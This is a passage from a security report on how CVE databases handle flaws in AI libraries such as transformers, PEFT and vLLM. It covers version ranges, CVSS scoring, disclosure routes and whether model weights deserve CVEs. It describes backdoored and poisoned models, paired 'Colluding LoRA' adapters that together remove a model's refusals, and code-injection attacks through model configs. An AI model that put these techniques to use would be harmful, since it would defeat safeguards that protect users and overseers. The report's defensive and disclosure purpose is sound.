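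| Training: transformers 4.57.6 | CVE-2026-5241 | PYSEC, GitLab | A config.json that selects LightGlue | Unclear, because the ranges conflict |
| Training: transformers 4.57.6 | CVE-2026-1839 | GitHub advisory | torch below 2.6 (installed) and an outside checkpoint | Unclear until the engineer tests whether transformers refuses the file |
| Training: PEFT 0.19.1 | CVE-2026-71281 | CVE record | torch below 2.6 (installed) and an outside cache file | Yes |
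| Training: torch 2.5.1 | CVE-2025-32434 | GitHub advisory | An outside pickle file in the old tar format | Yes |
| Training: torch 2.5.1 | CVE-2026-24747 | PYSEC | An outside pickle file | Yes |
| Serving: transformers 4.57.3 | CVE-2026-4372 | CVE record | kernels (absent) | No |
| Serving: transformers 4.57.3 | CVE-2026-1839 | GitHub advisory | torch below 2.6 (2.9.0 installed) | No |
| Serving: torch 2.9.0 | CVE-2026-24747 | PYSEC | An outside pickle file | Not with the current files |
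| Serving: vLLM 0.13.0 | CVE-2026-22807 | OSV | A model with a malicious auto_map entry | Not with the current model |
| Serving: vLLM 0.13.0 | CVE-2026-47155 | OSV | A model with parts that ignore the pinned commit | Not with the current model |
| Serving: vLLM 0.13.0 | CVE-2026-48746 | GitHub advisory | A malformed request | Yes, unless a proxy rejects it |

All twelve rows match by version, but only five show a clearly reachable flaw. Four of those are on the training machine, where the engineer opens unfamiliar files as part of the job. A stranger can reach the fifth, the API-key bypass, by sending a request.

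CVE-2026-4372 and CVE-2026-1839 each appear twice with different results, although the two machines run nearly the same release of transformers. The result for CVE-2026-4372 depends on whether the kernels package is installed, and the result for CVE-2026-1839 on the version of torch.

### Entries that a package query misses

OSV's entry for the PEFT flaw, last modified on 7 August 2026, had a Git range but no PyPI package and no aliases. A query for version 0.19.1 of the PyPI package peft would therefore not have matched it, even though the entry listed the Git tag v0.19.1 as affected.

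OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) is also limited to a Git range. OSV could not match version 5.3.0 to a commit, so it took the fix commit from the record's links and marked the whole history before it as affected. It then listed the tags in that history, which include v2.0.0 and v4.16.0 but not v4.57.3, v4.57.6 or v5.2.0, probably because Hugging Face tags most recent releases on side branches. Apart from one preview build of 4.56.1, every version listed is older than the first version Pluto Security considers vulnerable. A package query will find this flaw only if another OSV entry for it includes the PyPI package.

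A Linux distribution's security tracker may not help either. Debian's marks the PEFT flaw "NOT-FOR-US", a label for software that Debian does not package. Someone checking a Debian-based container could mistake that label for a sign that the container is unaffected, even though it may include a copy of PEFT installed with pip.

Links to fixes can also be wrong, which matters when a reviewer wants to compare the installed code with the fix. For the PyTorch flaw CVE-2026-24747, rated 8.8 in OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), Alexander Lent found that the commit and bug number in the NVD both seemed unrelated to the flaw. Lent found the correct patch by hand and linked it in a comment on Alexander B's Fedora report.

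### Version ranges that are too wide or too narrow

The CVE Program's record for CVE-2026-4372, *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected, not just those from 4.56.0 with kernels installed. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) shows no revision after 26 May, two days after the record was published.

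The record omits the kernels condition, and most installations that match it by version probably lacked that package. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions and about 1.7 million of kernels over roughly the six months before the fix. These counts are only a rough guide to the number of installations, since an automated build may download the same package many times a day. Pluto points out that the installations with kernels tend to be GPU servers with valuable data.

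The PEFT record has the opposite problem at the upper end of its range, which stops at 0.19.1. PEFT 0.20.0 came out on 28 July 2026, according to piwheels' *peft*, eight days before the record appeared. Lutra Security's copy of the record shows that versions outside the range count as unaffected by default, and OffSeq still showed the same range on 3 November. If the help-desk firm upgraded to PEFT 0.20.0, the warning would disappear, although Corgea found the same three calls in that version and in later development code.

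The lower end of the PEFT range is doubtful too. It starts at 0.6.0, released in 2023, but CorDA and LoRA-GA did not appear until 2024.

Three database entries list different affected versions for the LightGlue flaw, CVE-2026-5241. OSV's entry under the CVE number covers a single version, taken from a product identifier. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) covers every release up to 5.2.0, and GitLab's entry covers every release before 5.5.0.

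| Installed transformers | OSV, CVE entry | OSV, PYSEC entry | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.57.6 | No match | Match | Match |
| 5.2.0 | Match | Match | Match |
| 5.3.0 | No match | No match | Match |
| 5.5.0 | No match | No match | No match |

GitLab's upper limit is the most useful because it is tied to a fixed release. The PYSEC entry seems to list the version the reporter tested as the last affected one. Its lower limit can't be right, because the entry includes transformers releases from 2019 and LightGlue didn't exist until 2023.

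These errors have a common cause. A reporter knows which version they tested, and the maintainers know which one contains the fix, but finding where a flaw began means reading old code. Many records therefore start the affected range at version zero. In *VDB Woes*, the security writer Jericho (2026) calls the time this analysis takes one of the two biggest hurdles for vulnerability databases. A match on an old version may mean only that nobody has checked whether that version has the flaw.

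### Why one flaw has several scores

CVE-2026-5241 has a CVSS score of 7.7 in its official record, 8.0 in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946* (2026) and 9.6 in the PYSEC entry. The descriptions are almost identical. All three scores are based on an attack that works over a network, needs a user to do something, can affect systems beyond the vulnerable library, and has a high impact on confidentiality and integrity. They differ on three other metrics.

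| Source | Attack complexity | Privileges the attacker needs | Impact on availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official record, as copied by OSV | High | Low | None | 7.7 |
| Positive Technologies | High | None | None | 8.0 |
| PYSEC | Low | None | High | 9.6 |

CVSS 3.1 turns each choice into a number. For a flaw whose effects can spread beyond the vulnerable component, the formula is

score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10

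exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

The weight is 0.85 for a network attack vector and 0.62 for required user interaction. High attack complexity has a weight of 0.44, and low complexity 0.77. Needing low privileges has a weight of 0.68 here, and needing none 0.85. The official choices give an exploitability of 1.30 and an impact of 5.76, so the score is 1.08 × (1.30 + 5.76) ≈ 7.62, which rounds up to 7.7.

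Changing the privileges to "none" raises the score to 8.0. Changing the complexity to "low" as well raises it to 9.3, and adding a high impact on availability brings it to 9.6. The judgement about complexity therefore accounts for 1.3 of the 1.9 points between the lowest and highest scores.

"Low" seems the better choice for complexity, because the attacker uploads a repository and waits, and the formula already counts the victim's part under user interaction. "None" is hard to defend for availability, since code running with the victim's permissions could delete files or stop the server. The most debatable choice, which all three sources share, is that the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Without it, the PYSEC choices would give a score of 8.8.

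The vLLM flaw CVE-2025-66448 shows the same disagreement. In the official record, GitHub scored it 7.1, with high attack complexity and low privileges required. Wiz's *CVE-2025-66448* reports that NVD scored it 8.8. Changing the complexity to low would raise GitHub's score only to 8.0. If NVD kept the same attack vector, impact and scope, it must also have decided either that the attacker needs no privileges or that no user has to act. Either change raises the score by the same amount, so the score doesn't show which one NVD made.

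Pluto submitted a score of 9.6 for CVE-2026-4372, and Hugging Face lowered it to 7.8. The official record classifies the attack as local. Classifying it as a network attack would raise the score to 8.8, and also counting effects beyond the component would raise it to Pluto's 9.6. Both classifications have some basis. The CVSS specification counts tricking someone into opening a malicious document as a local attack, but here the library itself fetches the attacker's code from the internet. huntr assigned the CVE numbers for both this flaw and the LightGlue flaw. The LightGlue flaw is recorded as a network attack, although in both cases the victim loads a model from the Hub. LightGlue's score of 7.7 is therefore close to 7.8 only by coincidence, since the two attacks were classified differently.

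These scores are no lower when an attack needs a second component. Under version 3.1 of the CVSS specification, scorers must assume that the vulnerable software is already configured as the attack requires. A firm should check whether its own machines have all the components the attack needs before using the score to decide what to fix first.

### Evidence of attacks

A firm can also prioritize flaws by whether attackers have used them or are likely to. CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to have used in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days.

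These sources show little activity for the flaws discussed here. As of 26 May 2026, CISA had noted no exploitation of CVE-2026-4372. Wiz gives CVE-2025-66448 an EPSS probability of about 0.045% and reports that it is not in the KEV catalogue. OffSeq gives the PEFT flaw a probability of 0.4% and found no public exploit code for it in the two collections it checks.

Expel, a company that monitors customers' systems for attacks, looked at more than 1,250 CVE records across 50 AI vendors and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2%, or roughly 50. Expel defines this evidence broadly, including published demonstrations and changes in EPSS scores as well as real attacks. Its detailed table also gives exactly three exploited flaws for nine of ten products, the same number it chose to describe for each. The counts may therefore reflect that choice as much as attackers' behaviour.

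Expel's Hugging Face entry covers 39 records. It highlights three, which concern flaws in smolagents and LeRobot and an older flaw in transformers. None of the three is in the example table. Expel checked whether scanners from Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had a published identifier for each flaw. Coverage was 22%, which corresponds to two of the nine combinations of scanner and flaw. The true figure may be higher, because Expel looked at only one group of Tenable's checks and Qualys rarely publishes its identifiers. Even so, a general-purpose scanner may miss flaws in Hugging Face's software.

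The lack of reported attacks on the PEFT flaw is a reason to repair the API-key bypass first, but a weaker reason to leave the PEFT flaw unrepaired. An attack through a loaded file can finish without an error message, so many victims would have nothing to report.

### Why a query cannot count composition vulnerabilities

No field in a CVE record marks a flaw as compositional. A record can list several affected products, but that normally means each has the flaw, not that an attack needs them all. The closest equivalent is the product configuration, which can join two products with "and". The official record of CVE-2026-4372 contains no such configuration, so it does not connect transformers with kernels.

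Weakness types do not help either. The following four flaws all let a downloaded file start an attacker's code.

| Flaw | Composition vulnerability? | Weakness type |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Yes, narrowly | CWE-1066 from huntr, CWE-502 from NIST |
| CVE-2025-66448 | Yes | CWE-94 |
| CVE-2026-5241 | No | CWE-829 |
| CVE-2026-71281 | No | CWE-502 |

CWE-502 covers unsafe loading of stored objects, CWE-94 covers all kinds of code injection, and CWE-1066 covers missing controls on how a program stores or restores data. A search for CWE-502 returns one composition vulnerability and one flaw confined to PEFT, but misses the vLLM case. NVD shows two of these labels for CVE-2026-4372, so how that flaw is classified depends on whose label the search uses.

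Getting a count requires reading the records. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used language models to do this for about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. One model proposed a category for each record and another criticised the choice. The system classified about 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. About 1.05% of all the records concerned ordinary software flaws in the AI supply chain, and about 0.52% concerned attacks on AI models themselves. Records of these attacks became more common from 2024.

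Most flaws like those in the example table would belong in the supply-chain group, which has about 1,300 records. But the study had no category for flaws that need two components, and adding one would not have been enough, because neither a person nor a program could tell from the official description of CVE-2026-4372 that the attack needs kernels. Maugeri recommends using full advisories and other outside sources, which would help when someone has written the condition down.

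Any such count would omit harmful combinations of adapters, such as those in *Colluding LoRA*, because they have no faulty software version to list.

### What the NVD no longer adds

Many scanners depend on the product lists that NIST adds to CVE records. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given some records priority. IT Pro lists three priority groups: flaws in the KEV catalogue, those in software that the US federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical. NIST aims to process the KEV group within one business day.

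The change followed years of growth in submissions. NIST processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year before. At a conference on the day of the change, NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). By November, the year's total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). At its 2025 pace, NIST could process about two fifths of that in a year.

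If a record has no product list, a scanner that matches on NVD's lists may never connect it to an installed package. The scan report then looks the same as one for a package with no known flaws. Tools that use OSV or GitHub's reviewed advisories depend less on NIST, but they have the gaps already described. It is safer to use two tools with different sources and to investigate every result that only one reports.

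Corrections may also take longer to appear. NIST used to re-examine every record that changed after processing, but now does so only when it knows of a change that affects the data it added. If huntr added the kernels condition to CVE-2026-4372, the NVD's product list might stay the same until somebody asked for a review.

NIST still adds information to some machine-learning records. By 4 June, eleven days after CVE-2026-4372 was published, it had added a weakness type to the record. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to process a particular record, which is worth doing for a library the firm relies on. In August, NIST asked for public comments on modernising the database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In one reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to the wider CVE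 system.

### Letting suppliers describe the effect on their products

The CVE Program has tried another way to fill in missing conditions. A flaw in a library may be harmless in a product that contains the library, because the product ships with different settings or never calls the faulty code. Until now, each customer has had to work this out or ask the supplier. The program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot, launched on 1 April, in which suppliers state in the library's own CVE record whether their products are affected.

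Each addition identifies the flaw, the library, the supplier's product and how the library and product are related, and gives the product's status. It follows the approach of VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a type of machine-readable statement about whether a flaw affects a product. A scanner that reads these statements could drop a warning when the supplier has found the product unaffected. The CVE Board had expected three to five suppliers at first, but by May there were six: Cisco, HeroDevs, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Siemens. Siemens' *Increasing Vulnerability Transparency with Supplier-ADP* gives the example of CVE-2025-2884, a flaw that originated in the reference code for a security chip.

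The pilot was due to run until the end of July, with a formal review in August to decide whether and how to continue. Engineers can search for its additions in the official CVE list.

The idea suits composition vulnerabilities well because it gives the relationship between two products its own field. A supplier of a vLLM container could state that CVE-2026-4372 does not affect the container because it lacks kernels. But only suppliers that are CNAs could take part. TuranSec covers only projects that are not CNAs, so its record for PEFT suggests that Hugging Face is not a CNA and could not have taken part.

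A supplier's statement also covers only the product as shipped. If the help-desk firm bought such a container and an engineer later installed kernels in it, the statement would still read "not affected", and a scanner that used it would hide a warning the firm needed.

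## Reporting a flaw that lies between components

The databases contain only flaws that somebody has reported, so an engineer who discovers a dangerous combination of components may have to write the first report. This is harder than reporting an ordinary bug because several projects could make the fix, and the maintainers of each can reasonably reply that their own code works as intended.

### Choosing the maintainer

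The engineer should list every place where a change would stop the attack, then report the flaw first to the project whose security policy the attack violates. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". In CVE-2026-4372, the explicit policy was that loading a model with trust_remote_code off should not run downloaded code. The transformers project had set that policy, while the kernels package behaved as documented, so the transformers maintainers were the right people to tell first.

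How many programs a fix would protect also matters. X41 D-Sec reported the API-key bypass in vLLM to Starlette's maintainer, whose fix also protected other programs. However, that fix took three and a half months to become public, which is a good reason to tell the dependent program's maintainers at the same time.

If either of two projects could fix the flaw, it is better to report it to both in one private conversation than to each separately. Maintainers told separately may each assume that the other project will act, much as vLLM and transformers each left the trust_remote_code check to the other. The report should propose a specific change for each project.

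Persuading a maintainer also helps to get a CVE number, because CNAs should normally accept a supplier's decision that its product has a vulnerability. A flaw can sometimes still get a CVE record after a refusal. In January 2026 the CVE Board discussed a case in which a supplier's CNA and a second CNA, acting for a researcher, had disagreed about a report on open-source software. The second CNA took the dispute to MITRE and eventually published a record itself.

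Some findings are unlikely to get a CVE number, whichever CNA receives them. The rules advise CNAs not to count a bypass of an inherently imperfect detector as a vulnerability, so someone who finds a pickle file that evades a Hub scanner should tell the scanner's maker. The same advice applies when an authorised user has changed a well-documented setting from its default. A report should therefore show that the attack works with default settings, or explain why the flaw violates a security guarantee that still holds with the changed setting.

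### Finding the CNA

The CVE Program's public list of partners gives each CNA's scope and contact details. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024) quotes the 2024 version of the rules, which requires that the CNA with the most appropriate scope have the first opportunity to assign a number. This CNA is often the supplier, but not for most of the example stack. huntr assigned CVE numbers to three of the transformers flaws, TuranSec assigned one to the PEFT flaw, and GitHub is responsible for the record of at least one vLLM flaw. A reporter who finds a problem between these libraries may have to deal with three CNAs.

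When CNAs disagree about scope, the organisations that supervise them decide first, and the CVE Board makes any final decision. A CNA loses its right of first refusal if it accepts requests only under terms that restrict assigning and publishing CVE numbers. The reporter may then go to another CNA, which could matter if a bounty platform demanded silence as a condition of reporting.

Finding the right recipient for a report became harder in 2026. At a CVE Program forum in July, Daniel Larson of CISA described AI tools that find flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects where nobody is clearly responsible for assigning a CVE number (CVE Program, 2026). In August, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) counted more than 530 CNAs, the organizations authorized to assign these numbers. One of them, GitHub, had already published over 7,000 that year.

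AI companies that find flaws on a large scale may become CNAs under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. If a supplier is already a CNA, the AI company must let it assign the CVE numbers for flaws in its own products. Other suppliers may choose a CNA, and the AI company can assign a number if no CNA has done so within 72 hours. The pilot forbids assigning a number when an attack needs an installation that is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security.

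That last condition could exclude some composition vulnerabilities, because a combination may be possible but rare. The reporter should show that people install the parts together. This would have been easy for CVE-2026-4372, because the "all" extra of transformers included kernels.

### The evidence that a report needs

Maintainers now receive many long, polished reports that describe no real vulnerability. At the July forum, Stig Palmquist of the Comprehensive Perl Archive Network asked reporters for the minimum detail needed to understand and reproduce a problem, preferably with a test and a proposed patch. A report on a composition vulnerability can still be short, but it needs the exact version or commit of every part, a sentence on what each part contributes, and a test showing that removing any one part stops the effect.

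In CVE-2026-4372, the configuration file supplies a repository's address, transformers passes it on, and kernels downloads and runs the code there. The table shows a removal test for this flaw, with expected results based on Pluto Security's account. The reporter owns both test repositories, and the package in the second one only creates an empty marker file.

| Run | Change from run 1 | Expected result |
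|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: transformers 5.2.0, kernels, and a configuration file with the extra field | Marker file appears |
| 2 | Delete the extra field | No marker |
| 3 | Uninstall kernels | No marker |
| 4 | Use transformers 5.3.0 | No marker |
| 5 | Use the last transformers release before 4.56.0 | No marker |
| 6 | None | Marker file appears |

The test needs transformers to run, so runs 4 and 5 use other versions of it instead of removing it. These runs also help to locate the first and last affected versions. The public records of this flaw got the first one wrong. Run 6 confirms that the setup still works, so the earlier failures had the intended cause. Installing or removing one package can change others, so the reporter should save the output of `pip freeze` with each run.

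Changing one condition at a time takes five runs for four conditions, whereas trying every combination takes 2⁴ = 16. The shorter test shows that each condition is necessary in this setup, but it can't rule out other ways to cause the same harm.

For a pair of adapters, the four versions from the earlier test procedure serve the same purpose. One harmful answer is weak evidence, because models occasionally make mistakes anyway. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, argue that a report about a model must meet a statistical standard that software bug reports don't. The reporter should therefore give the number of requests and harmful answers for each version, along with the merge settings.

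The report should also suggest wording for the CVE record that names the second component in the first sentence. Other databases copy that description, and a missing condition is hard to add later. The pilot for AI companies recommends putting deployment dependencies in the record, possibly in its configurations field. If huntr's record had mentioned kernels, the help-desk firm could have dismissed the warning for its serving machine without reading anything else.

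### Three routes for a private report

A reporter can write to the maintainers through a private GitHub advisory, submit the flaw to huntr, or ask CERT/CC to coordinate.

| Route | Best use | A difficulty from a real case |
|---|---|---|
| Private GitHub advisory | One project can make the repair | Pluto's advisory may not have alerted the right people at Hugging Face |
| huntr | The reporter wants a bounty, or huntr covers the library | Its triage bot wrongly closed Pluto's report |
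| CERT/CC | Several makers must act, or a maintainer does not reply | Its first note on CVE-2026-80047 gave a range that it later changed |

huntr promises a first response and a review within nine days each on its page for transformers, huntr's *huggingface / transformers*, but gives no time for a fix. Among the reports listed there from April and May 2026, one with a critical rating had ended as a duplicate, and several others were marked "self closed".

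A supplier can also reject a report that somebody else considers serious. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of unknown flaws from researchers, sent a transformers flaw to an outside bounty programme in October 2025. The vendor rejected it after a month, and the initiative published it on 18 December as *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers HuBERT convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025). An attack required the victim to convert a malicious checkpoint, which Hugging Face may have regarded as the user's responsibility. A second Zero Day Initiative advisory (2025) covers a flaw that was submitted in November 2024, rejected in December and published a year later.

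CERT/CC is the most suitable of the three routes when a flaw involves several makers. Its form accepts reports about any maker's system and lets the reporter stay anonymous, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 12 reporting systems. It is also one of only two that ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public. However, the form is longer, with 13 required answers.

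CERT/CC may publish before the supplier has responded. For the flaw that saved a file before the user consented, CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on 4 August 2026 and published its note 28 days later, when the company's status was still "unknown". The early note warned users, but anyone who copied its version range would have had to correct it.

For most composition vulnerabilities, the engineer should first report the flaw through the maintainers' private channel, and also contact CERT/CC if a second project must act. If the engineer gets no sensible reply through one channel within about a week, they should send the same evidence through another and tell both recipients that they have done so.

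### How CVE-2026-4372 became public

Pluto Security needed three channels to get its report to the right people. Its timeline, combined with the date of GitHub's advisory, which CIRCL (2026) gives, shows that the flaw was repaired quickly but announced slowly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | Hugging Face releases transformers 4.56.0, the first vulnerable version |
| 23 February 2026 | Pluto reports the flaw to huntr |
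| Late February | huntr's triage bot closes the report as a duplicate, and Pluto files a private GitHub advisory |
| 2 March | A Hugging Face maintainer posts a proposed fix in public |
| 3 March | Hugging Face accepts the fix into the code, and Pluto emails the company's security team |
| 4 March | Hugging Face releases version 5.3.0 with the fix |
| 6 March | Hugging Face arranges with huntr to reopen the report |
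| Late March | huntr validates the report and reserves a CVE number |
| 24 May | The CVE record appears |
| 26 May | GitHub's database publishes an advisory |

The bot matched Pluto's report to one from 3 February 2024 about a different problem. Comparing the dates would have exposed the mistake, because transformers couldn't load kernels until March 2025. huntr's system also automatically lowered Pluto's standing as a reporter. If Pluto had accepted the closure, the flaw might have stayed unfixed much longer.

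Hugging Face released the fix within 10 days of the report, counting both the first and last day. The CVE record came 81 days after the release. Until then, the only public notice was one item in the release notes, which mentioned a security vulnerability among several kernel fixes. The item gave no severity, CVE number or indication that the flaw bypassed trust_remote_code.

Publishing a fix before the full explanation can protect users by giving them time to upgrade before attackers learn how the flaw works. In this case, the proposed fix had been public since 2 March under the title "Fix kernels security issue". An attacker who read the code change could have worked out the flaw two days before the repaired release, and most users had no reason to hurry to upgrade once it came out. A brief advisory on 4 March, giving the severity and the kernels condition but no details of the attack,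 would have served users better.

The incorrect closure explains only part of the delay. huntr had validated the report by late March, about two months before the record appeared, and Pluto doesn't explain that gap. Reporters can reduce the risk of such delays by agreeing on a publication date when the maintainers accept the flaw, and by asking for the advisory to be published with the fixed release.

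OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026) lists the PyPI package transformers, which OSV's entry under the CVE number does not, but its description repeats the original record's claim that all versions before 5.3.0 are vulnerable. A reporter who checks for such copies soon after publication can ask the CNA to correct the original.

### What the download figures show

Pluto counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions in PyPI's public data, roughly 35% of all transformers downloads between the releases of 4.56.0 and 5.3.0. The busiest week, at the start of February 2026, had 13.7 million.

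An attack also required the kernels package, which was downloaded only about 1.7 million times over the same period, or once for every 136 downloads of a vulnerable transformers version. If machines downloaded both packages equally often, fewer than 1% of the vulnerable installations could have had kernels. That assumption may be wrong in either direction, and the data don't show which version of transformers was on the machines that installed kernels.

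The flaw affected only machines with the kernels package installed, which must have reduced the number exposed, probably by a great deal. Pluto argues that this requirement "concentrated rather than reduced" the risk, because GPU servers with valuable credentials are the most likely to have the package. The exposed machines may well have been attractive targets, but download counts don't show what a machine stores. Weekly downloads of kernels rose ninefold during the period, so the same flaw would have exposed more machines had it lasted longer.

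The figures are even weaker evidence of actual attacks. A victim had to load a model whose configuration file contained the malicious field, and Pluto reports no case of this. It points instead to Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a malicious repository on the Hub that had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours before its removal. Victims had to run a script themselves, so an attack through the normal loading function could have been easier. The case shows that a malicious repository can become popular quickly, though the download count does not measure how many infections resulted.

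Downloads after the fix better show how users responded. Fixed versions overtook vulnerable ones in the week of 5 April, 32 days after the release. Nearly three months after the release, the vulnerable share of all downloads had dropped to 23%. Vulnerable versions still had 7 to 8 million downloads a week, only slightly below the average of about 8.6 million before the fix (232 million over 27 weeks).

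Pluto blames the quiet release note for the slow change, but the size of the upgrade is at least as plausible a cause. Many users had 4.57.x releases, and the only fix Pluto recommended was in version 5.3.0, so they had to move to a new major version and retest their other libraries.

### Whether model weights should have CVE numbers

Everyone in the CVE-2026-4372 case agreed that a library needed repair. There is no such agreement about flaws in a model's weights.

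NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most proposed CVEs for models actually describe a flaw in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or behaviour common to all models. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. An attacker may extract secrets with crafted queries, but the database is working as designed, and the website's programmers should have restricted the queries. On this view, if a model can be tricked into a harmful answer, the application should check the model's answers and limit who can query it.

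NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE number. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem specific enough to this model that a number would help users identify and fix it? NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost every case. A record that one model can be fooled by hostile input would add little, since every other model can be too.

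Deliberate poisoning is the exception. If an attacker trains a backdoor into a model, the harmful weights are in a specific file that people can identify and track. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may warrant a CVE, although it thinks checks on a model's origin will often work better.

CVE-2019-20634, an early CVE described by Cattell and Ghosh, supports NVIDIA's main argument. It concerned a machine-learning system from the email-security company Proofpoint. The system returned such detailed scores that attackers could copy its model with relatively few queries. Proofpoint repaired this in the application, not in the weights, by limiting the information that its service returned.

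Zafran, a security company that advocates identifiers for models, argues that defenders find it harder to write detection rules and set deadlines for repairs if each researcher describes a poisoning attack differently. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) calls for a catalogue that includes backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It favours building the catalogue into existing systems such as the CVE Program, because companies already use them. CNAs may choose to assign a CVE ID to a product that someone has modified to do harm, so the paper's claim that the program excludes backdoored models is too strong.

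Cattell and Ghosh agree with NVIDIA that the CVE system suits models badly, but they want a separate public process for reporting model flaws. Repairing a model may require retraining, and a company that offers a model as an online service can change it without a visible version number. They also worry that a company could dismiss a valid report by claiming its model's overall error rate is acceptable. They propose that developers state a model's purpose and limits on its model card, so that an independent panel can judge reports against them.

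The main disagreement is about what an identifier is for. NVIDIA is right that most model flaws don't qualify if the purpose is to lead users to a patch. But if an identifier is also useful for warning people to avoid a file, a backdoored model qualifies even though nobody will ever repair it. NVIDIA concedes much of this second point in its exception.

### The working group's playbook

The CVE Program has been trying to settle these questions since 2024. Its AI working group grew out of informal meetings, and minutes published in August 2024 show the Board asking for a charter so that it could vote on the group (CVE Program, 2024). By January 2025 the group had asked its members which AI flaws should receive CVE numbers. *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (CVE Program, 2025) describes the answers as "surprisingly mixed".

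Draft guidance was circulating by May 2025, when the group was also planning tags to mark AI-related records, according to the CVE Program (2025). The group then worked on a playbook for deciding which AI flaws get CVE numbers. CVE Board minutes list 7 July as the expected date of a first draft.

The group presented its draft to the CVE Board on 1 October 2025. It focused on flaws in how software loads models and on prompt injection, in which a model reads text containing hostile instructions. The group told the Board that most issues arise in the applications that use models, a view close to NVIDIA's. Board members had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

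The program does not appear to have published it since, and the notes of the July 2026 forum on AI and vulnerabilities don't mention it. CNAs therefore still have to judge model-weight cases by the general rules, and two of them could reach different decisions about the same backdoored model.

### Adapters that are harmful only together

The adapters in *Colluding LoRA*, which are harmless alone and remove a model's refusals together, are a difficult case for both sides.

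NVIDIA's first question has no clear answer here, because each adapter works as advertised and NVIDIA treats a model that gives forbidden answers as a failure of the application around it. The second question is easier, because a specific pair of files causes the harm and a public warning that named both would help users avoid it. The pair also fits the reasons for NVIDIA's exception, since somebody created it deliberately and others can reproduce the effect. But NVIDIA describes that exception as a backdoor in specific weight files, and neither file contains a complete backdoor.

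Assigning the CVE number to the framework, PEFT, would not help, because PEFT adds the adapters' weight changes exactly as its users ask. Everyone who has the library would get warnings, and its maintainers could remove the cause only by forbidding people to combine adapters. They could add a warning or a test, but neither would patch the vulnerable pair of adapters.

Assigning CVE numbers to models also has problems. A separate number for each adapter would label a file as vulnerable even though it passes every test on its own. One number would have to cover the pair of adapters, and the affected version would be two commits, one for each adapter. A CVE record's product configuration could join the two with "and", but most scanners look for installed packages and would never examine the adapters. The record would also have no fixed version.

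An attacker could also evade such a record with little effort by retraining an adapter slightly and uploading it under another name. The new file would have a different hash but could have the same effect. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) discusses ways to measure how closely a new model or file resembles known malicious ones. Measuring resemblance seems better suited to colluding adapters than using a fixed identifier, though a detector would still have to find both members of a pair.

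An identifier makes more sense for SMOKE, in which one altered model becomes harmful after a user merges it with an ordinary one, because the warning could identify a single model that nobody should merge. If adapters from two honest developers happen to weaken refusals together, neither position helps much, because there is no poisoned file to catalogue and no faulty program to repair. A note on both model cards would probably reach more of the affected users than an entry in any database.

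### Where such findings go now

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the closest equivalent of the CVE list for models. Volunteers submit flaws to it, including bias and poor performance as well as security problems. For their March 2026 review, Krawczyk and colleagues counted its public entries and found 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports, only two of them from 2025. AVID's categories include compromised models, but the review describes the database as focused on development rather than deployment, so a harmful combination that arises when a user merges two adapters would fit poorly.

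The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents by March 2026. It records harm or near-harm from AI systems that people have used. A laboratory demonstration with two adapters would count at most as a potential harm, which the database lists separately.

Private catalogues accept such findings more readily. Promptfoo's catalogue has an entry for Colluding LoRA that includes suggested defences but assigns no severity. A search by CVE number or package name will not find it.

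FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues propose, would let a reporter send one report to many recipients. The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Hugging Face, CERT/CC and several AI developers. Reporters had complained of filling in many forms with overlapping questions, and recipients seldom passed reports on to others who were affected. FLARE-AI's form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It produces a machine-readable file, which the reporter can keep private or send to chosen developers, coordinators and databases.

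When a report names a model, the software adds its developer to the recipients. For a report about a pair of adapters, this would probably add the company that trained the base model, which has little power over either adapter. The paper leaves flaws that spread through fine-tuning and other parts of the supply chain to future work. FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when the paper appeared, and Longpre and colleagues give no figures for its use beyond test sessions with security researchers.

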